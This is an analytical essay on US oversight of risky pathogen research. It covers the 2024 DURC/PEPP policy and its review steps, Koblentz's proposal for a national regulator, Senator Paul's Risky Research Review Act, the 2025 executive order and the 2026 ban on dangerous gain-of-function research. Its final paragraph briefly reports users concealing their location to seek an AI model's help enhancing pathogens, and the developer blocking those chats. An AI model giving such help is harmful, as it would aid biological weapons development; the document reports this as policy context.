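Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of the 2003 SARS virus, and one experiment might help the virus spread between people. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must first recognise this. The proposal then goes to NIH with a note that it may fall within Category 2.

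NIH reviews the science of a proposed project before the university reviews its risks. If NIH is considering funding the project, it notifies the university, whose institutional review entity checks the investigator's assessment. The entity is a committee of at least five people, including some with expertise in biosafety. Anyone who is involved in the project or has a direct financial interest in it must step aside. The committee decides which category applies and informs NIH within 30 days of its review. NIH can overrule the decision. The committee and the investigator also weigh the project's risks against its benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. NIH should receive the plan within 90 days of the committee's decision.

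Because the experiment is in Category 2, NIH refers it to a review panel at HHS. The panel's members must come from offices that do not report directly to the head of the body that may fund the work. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies have a chance to share what they know. The panel applies seven criteria, most of them similar to those in P3CO. Under the policy, the research "will satisfy" these criteria, which is firmer than HHS's earlier commitment to "consider" its list.

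The panel makes a recommendation, but the final decision belongs to an official of at least assistant secretary rank, someone with the statutory power to award the money, or a designee. The experiment cannot start until the funding agency determines that the benefits justify the risks and approves the plan. The policy does not specify what happens if the panel advises against a project the agency wants to fund, whereas under P3CO a refusal by HHS was binding.

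If the project goes ahead, the team reports to NIH twice a year. If another part of the work unexpectedly appears to fall under Category 1 or 2, the investigator must stop that part and notify NIH and the university. A university that breaks the rules can lose funding for the project and for its other life science research. The university is also responsible for any partner that receives part of the grant from it.

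A Category 1 project follows the same route as far as NIH, where a senior official decides, and HHS never reviews it. The choice of category therefore matters a great deal, and the investigator and the university make it first. NIH can question any proposal, but only if someone there notices a problem. The policy's check on these choices is weak because OSTP and the agencies "may" review a sample of Category 2 decisions for consistency but are not required to.

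### Koblentz's testimony

Six weeks after the policy appeared, Koblentz told the Senate that it was "a significant step forward" because it consolidated several earlier policies, covered more pathogens and types of research, and applied to all federally funded work. The policy went some way towards the national policy that he and Casagrande had proposed in 2023, but it did not create the new agency they wanted to run it.

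He told the senators that the list of agents had grown from 14 to about 95. The 2012 policy lists 15, with separate entries for botulinum toxin and the bacteria that produce it. The checklist in the 2024 guidance has 92 entries, several of which cover more than one species, so "about 95" is fair.

Because of this growth, Koblentz asked Congress to fund an education programme, led by HHS and starting as soon as possible. Many microbiologists would come under the rules for the first time, and they, along with students, administrators and biosafety staff, would have to learn how to recognise covered research and plan for its risks. He found the 84 pages of guidance helpful but took their length as a sign of how complex the subject is. A project needs full review only if it is also likely to produce one of the nine outcomes, so a list six times as long need not mean six times as many full reviews.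 But every federally funded laboratory that works with a listed agent has to assess whether its research might produce one, and people who have never done this are likely to need help.

His other request, prompted by the Boston University case, was for a law that would let agencies extend oversight to an institution's privately funded work. The policy already provides for this where an agency has the legal authority. The agency should then have institutions attest that they review their privately funded research in the same way, and report each year how many studies they reviewed. But when NIH (2025) announced its plans for applying the policy, it "strongly encouraged" institutions to review this work and did not require them to attest that they had.

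That would have been a step backwards in one respect. NIH (2014) had told institutions with federal life science funding that the 2014 policy covered research with the 15 agents "regardless of funding source", and that they must report any privately funded DURC within 30 days. The executive branch had already attached a condition of this kind to its funding. This weakens the case that only Congress can act, although the 2014 rule could not have covered the Boston University experiment because the COVID-19 virus was not on its list. Epstein thinks either new legislation or new regulations under existing law could bring private research under the 2024 policy. Koblentz's route has the advantage that a clear statute would remove doubt about an agency's authority.

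The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains why the policy does not apply to laboratories without federal money. Apart from the select agent rules, no general federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, so policies like this one work through the terms of grants and contracts.

### Support, a missing condition and the burden on institutions

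The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* called the policy "a major step forward" that clarified who was responsible for what. Like Koblentz, the center wanted Congress to extend the rules to private research and fund their implementation. It also wanted quarterly reports from funding agencies and quarterly White House reviews of classified life science research. The policy asks agencies to publish a joint annual report on the types of Category 2 experiments they have funded. That is more than HHS published under P3CO, but the report would not cover projects that agencies turned down.

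Epstein's main objection is that the 2024 policy's criteria for Category 2 leave out the P3CO condition he considers most important, that the pathogen be a credible source of a future human pandemic. A panel could therefore approve the creation of a virus that would almost certainly never have arisen in nature, as long as it thought the benefits justified the risks. A careful panel might reject such a project, but it would have to rely on estimates of risk and benefit that experts have never been able to agree on. OSTP should have kept the condition, which would rule the project out without those estimates.

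Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who would have had to run the system. They supported the policy's aims but found the text wordy, repetitive and open to different readings. One said that the people applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants did not know what inspections would involve and had no new money for the extra administration. Some feared that research would move to places with looser rules.

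The organisers invited the participants, and nobody had yet used the policy, so the workshop recorded the problems experienced staff expected but could not measure how often they would have occurred. Some of the confusion is clear from the documents, however. The policy names smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus as eradicated or extinct. The guidance adds the H2N2 influenza virus that circulated from 1957 to 1968, so someone who read only the policy could miss that any work with it belongs in Category 2.

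In the consultation on the 2014 policy, eight comments warned that a longer list of agents would harm research, but one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment work foresaw no extra burden. The burden of the 2024 policy would probably also have varied, falling hardest on institutions with little review in place. Six weeks before the policy was due to take effect, the American Society for Microbiology, a biosafety association and COGR (2025), which represents research universities, were still asking NIH for a meeting about how it would work.

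### May 2025

NIH had planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's January plan and announced that the order's definitions superseded NIH's implementation of the policy. NIH also stopped accepting new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category the order had created.

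In June, NIH issued a second *Implementation Update* (2025) and began to terminate or suspend existing projects in that category. It gave grant holders until the end of the month to find any it had missed. It used the order's seven outcomes, which closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy but are not limited to 15 agents. On this evidence, NIH never put the two-category system into operation, but its notices do not show what other agencies did.

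Universities had to work out which rules applied. The University of Utah's *Dual Use Research of Concern Policy and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025), approved on 6 May, treats the 2024 policy as in effect from that day. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* told researchers to expect a revised or new policy, and warned that there was no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside the order. According to the CITI Program, a provider of research training, a new federal policy dated 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 one, after a wait of more than a year.

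## Who should decide: an agency, a board or a federal review body

Under the 2024 policy, the department funding an experiment would also have made the final decision on whether it was too dangerous. Koblentz sees this as a conflict of interest, as do people who disagree with him on most other issues. In 2024 he asked Congress for a new regulator. Senator Rand Paul wants a board that can veto grants. Under the Trump administration's July 2026 policy, proposals go to an "independent third-party review body" that the funding agencies themselves set up.

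### A national agency

In his Senate testimony, Koblentz described the regulator as an independent federal agency to reduce the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse in biology. He cited a 2022 article by Ryan Ritterson and colleagues that had called for such an agency. The agency's rules on laboratory safety, laboratory security and dual-use research would bind private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. It would also sponsor research on what makes laboratories safer, train scientists and laboratory managers, and investigate accidents and security breaches. Laboratories could report accidents to it on a no-fault basis, so that nobody would have a reason to hide them.

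Koblentz's argument about conflicts of interest rests on NIH's record under P3CO. He cites its handling of the EcoHealth grant, its silence about how it reviewed projects, and misleading statements about the mpox experiment. These cases show weak oversight, but they don't prove that the wish to fund research caused it, since unclear rules could have produced some of the same mistakes. Separating funding from oversight still has a good precedent. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Koblentz's three models.

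His other reason is private research. A company with no federal life science funding can modify most select agents, or pathogens outside that list, without reviewing the work for dual-use risks or getting approval from any government agency. Koblentz told the senators that the private sector performs about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States, a figure from a then forthcoming study by Daniel Greene and colleagues. He also mentioned an illegal biotech company in Reedley, California, that was storing human pathogens without proper safety measures until officials discovered it by luck. The 25 percent covers all human pathogen research, so it doesn't measure how much dangerous work escapes review, but a regulator with no authority over private labs would still miss a large part of the field.

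The other two models are the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The choice among the three matters more than Koblentz's testimony suggests. The nuclear and aviation regulators approve a reactor or an aircraft design before anyone uses it. The highway agency sets standards, lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and orders recalls when something goes wrong. A biology regulator that required advance approval could delay every experiment it covers. One that followed the highway model would delay very few, but a recall is little use once a virus has escaped.

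Koblentz did not choose between these options, and his testimony gives no budget, time limit for reviews or scale of penalties, which leaves objections about cost and delay unanswered. An agency would need inspectors, lawyers and scientists, many of them hired from the same small pool of biosafety specialists that laboratories rely on. It could limit these problems by requiring advance approval only for the few experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen and applying general standards to everything else.

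Independent public oversight outside the department that funds the research would also require action by Congress, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out.

### Senator Paul's board

A narrower bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency in the executive branch. The President would appoint its nine members: an executive director, five life scientists and two national security experts from outside government, and a biosafety expert. The board would review only federal funding, so it would address Koblentz's concern about NIH but would not cover private research.

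The bill defines "high-risk" research as DURC on a "high-consequence pathogen", or any experiment that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. A pathogen qualifies if it meets the 2024 policy's test for pandemic potential or if the bill names it. The named pathogens include the Ebola, Nipah and mpox viruses and the plague bacterium. According to Congress Docket, a bill tracker, the board would decide whether an agency may fund a high-risk project and what minimum controls the project needs. No earlier advisory board had the power to make such decisions.

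In *A Risky Review of Research* (2024), published on the Pandora Report's website, Koblentz and two biosafety professionals, Gillum and Moritz, examined the version of Paul's bill that a Senate committee approved in September 2024. They still opposed the bill, but found three improvements on Paul's first draft: a seat for a biosafety expert, faster review in emergencies, and a clearer definition of high-risk research that came closer to the 2024 policy.

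Their biggest complaint was that the board could review and block any federally funded life science proposal, high-risk or not. Federal agencies spent $42.5 billion on life sciences research in 2020, and the bill defines the field broadly enough to include genomics and ordinary biomedical work. The board could also vote to add pathogens and types of experiment to its remit, and it would not have to ask for public comment on its review procedures.

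They are right that a veto over all of biology is far too much. But the board needs some power to look beyond the proposals that agencies send it. If it saw only what NIH chose to forward, it would have the same blind spot as P3CO. A better bill would let the board call in a proposal involving a pathogen when it has reason to think the proposal was misclassified.

The critics also objected to the bill's paperwork. Every applicant for life science funding would have to attest whether the research was high-risk. The funding agency would forward the positive attestations to the board and certify that the negative ones were valid. Koblentz and colleagues expected agencies to scrutinise every proposal for fear of the bill's penalties, which they considered less draconian than those in the first draft but still stiff. That would slow all life science funding, including funding for harmless work.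 The delay would be a real drawback, but if nobody checked the negative answers, the system would depend on researchers recognising and declaring their own dangerous projects. Agencies could do most of the checks quickly, because a proposal that involves no pathogen or toxin needs very little checking.

They also calculated that review could take up to 150 days, with 30 days' notice from the agency and 120 days for the board. Five months is a tolerable wait for research that could start a pandemic. NIH's figure of 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year under the older DURC policies suggests that the number affected need not be large. The authors worried that researchers and agencies would label ordinary projects high-risk to protect themselves, leaving the board with too many to review in time.

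Their last objection was political. Two congressional committees would have access to all of the board's records, and the board would have to brief Congress every quarter. The board could also audit past grants that agencies had judged not to be high-risk, a power the authors thought Paul had designed to investigate the EcoHealth grant. They feared that scientists would avoid federal money and turn to private or foreign funders with little or no oversight. Koblentz's agency would also have to answer to Congress, as every federal regulator does, and a hostile committee could obstruct its work. But unlike Paul's board, it would cover the private laboratories to which researchers might otherwise move, which is the strongest reason to prefer Koblentz's design.

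Supporters of the bill start from the failures of the existing system. *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), from Senator Rand Paul's office, presents the board as the first independent oversight body for high-risk life science research and quotes Paul's demand for accountability after COVID-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues that final approval of grants for such research should move from NIH to scientists and security experts with no agency bias or private financial interest. Koblentz makes the same argument about bias. But the critics warned that a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude everyone who has done high-risk research, leaving the board without people who understand it.

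The full Senate never voted on the 2024 bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). Paul and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 that July. The Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim voted against it, and the House has a companion bill, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The 2025 text keeps the board's power to expand its own remit. The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on 17 September 2025, the last action listed by Congress Docket. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

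### The executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, changed the conditions for federal funding, which a president can do without Congress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) describes an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries with insufficient oversight. The order also suspended such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that OSTP had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The new policy came more than ten months after that deadline.

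Koblentz called the order "quite problematic" and "incredibly disruptive for the biomedical research community" in an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In an answer reproduced in the Schar School's *Gregory Koblentz* (2025), he asked for a transparent process that involved everyone with a stake in the new policy. He thought this would produce better rules and make people more willing to accept them, and he had made a similar argument about collaboration in 2014. He said the administration was "off to a bad start" because it had issued the order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect.

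Other reactions were more mixed. *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes stronger oversight as potentially positive. Its main concern was the pause, because the order did not define the suspended research well and could halt a broad range of experiments. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* reports that some researchers welcomed tighter rules, but several experts found the wording vague and too broad. The administration therefore had plenty of warning about definitions when it wrote the full policy.

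### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also do significant harm to society. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
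- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

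The rule applies to any microorganism or toxin that can cause harm, rather than to a list of pathogens. The harm to society can be to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and it can come from information alone. Recreating horsepox with federal money could now be prohibited, though the 2024 policy apparently would not have covered it.

Research that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes, with the same possible harm to society, is "potential" DGOF research. An agency can fund it after the review body has checked that it is not the prohibited kind. Researchers must submit a plan that changes the experiment to rule out a prohibited result. Earlier rules let promised benefits justify creating an enhanced pathogen, and the new policy is supposed to prevent that.

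A ban on the worst experiments is a good idea, and it adds a condition that no promised benefit can override, which the 2024 policy lacked. But the line between reviewable and forbidden experiments is unclear. The policy reuses the 2024 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" to define "the potential" to produce an outcome, which makes an experiment reviewable. It never defines "substantial risk", which makes one forbidden. Adapting a virus to infect laboratory mice, for instance, changes its host range, so how the policy treated the experiment would depend on whether reviewers thought the result could harm society.

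A footnote also reintroduces benefits, with an instruction to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. Since that harm is part of the definition of DGOF research, a reviewer could use the expected benefits to decide that a project falls outside it. This may spare useful vaccine research, but it also weakens the ban.

*NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya praising the policy as a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research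 would leave the country less able to deal with infectious diseases. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards but wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead of a ban. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules.

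### Private money and punishment

Any institution that receives federal life science funding must now check all of its research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research to its main federal funder every year. This is close to the condition Koblentz asked for after the Boston University experiment, but institutions only have to find and report the work. The policy "strongly encourages" them to stop privately funded DGOF research. Laboratories with no federal money get the same encouragement, with a warning that ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for funds. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

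A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. An institution may be held responsible for an employee's violation. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue for three times its losses.

Severe penalties make sense for a scientist who lies about a dangerous experiment. But under the policy, anyone who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected prohibited result also risks them. Researchers have 24 hours to report once an experiment may meet the definition, so someone who realises a month late that theirs did has a strong reason to keep quiet. No-fault reporting, which Koblentz proposed for accidents, would work better here, with the five-year ban reserved for deliberate concealment.

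### How independent is the review body?

The U.S. government policy calls the new panel "independent" and "third-party", but the agencies that fund the research set it up. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The panel must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't say whether working for a funding agency counts as a conflict. The 2024 policy was stricter about keeping reviewers separate from the funder. The new policy also doesn't give members fixed terms or protection against dismissal, and the Executive Office of the President has final clearance over how agencies carry out the policy.

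The panel also only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. The panel should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable", a shorter target than the 120 days in Paul's bill. The policy does not explain what happens if the panel judges a project to be prohibited and the agency disagrees. The agency is barred from funding DGOF research, but nobody has clear authority to settle whether a project is DGOF research.

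In other ways the panel is an improvement. A single body for the whole government should be more consistent than a separate one in each department, and it must report publicly every year on its recommendations. It can also check up to 25 percent of negative attestations, the signed statements by researchers that their projects are not DGOF research. This partly addresses the blind spot in P3CO, although the policy does not require any checks. Even if the panel checked the full 25 percent at random, there would be a 75 percent chance that the sample did not include a particular false statement. If an institution submitted five false statements, the sample would include at least one about 76 percent of the time. That is a reasonable deterrent for an institution with many projects, provided the auditors can spot the problem.

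This is an advisory panel with some useful powers of inspection, but calling it "independent" is too generous. Koblentz wanted to separate funding decisions from risk assessments. The policy has a separate panel review the risks but leaves the decision to the funder. The administration could fix part of this without Congress by drawing reviewers from outside the funding agencies and promising not to fund any project the panel rejects. But a later administration could easily withdraw that promise unless it were written into statute.

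The review body was due by 18 October 2026. Guidance for institutions and a list of foreign entities of concern were due by 17 November. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Delay matters because the suspension of potential DGOF research stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Until then, projects the policy would allow after review must wait along with those it bans.

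### Computational research

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes making or modifying the agent in a laboratory. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out that Anthropic blocked the chats even though no law required it to. A policy that works through American grants has little effect on researchers abroad who don't receive them.
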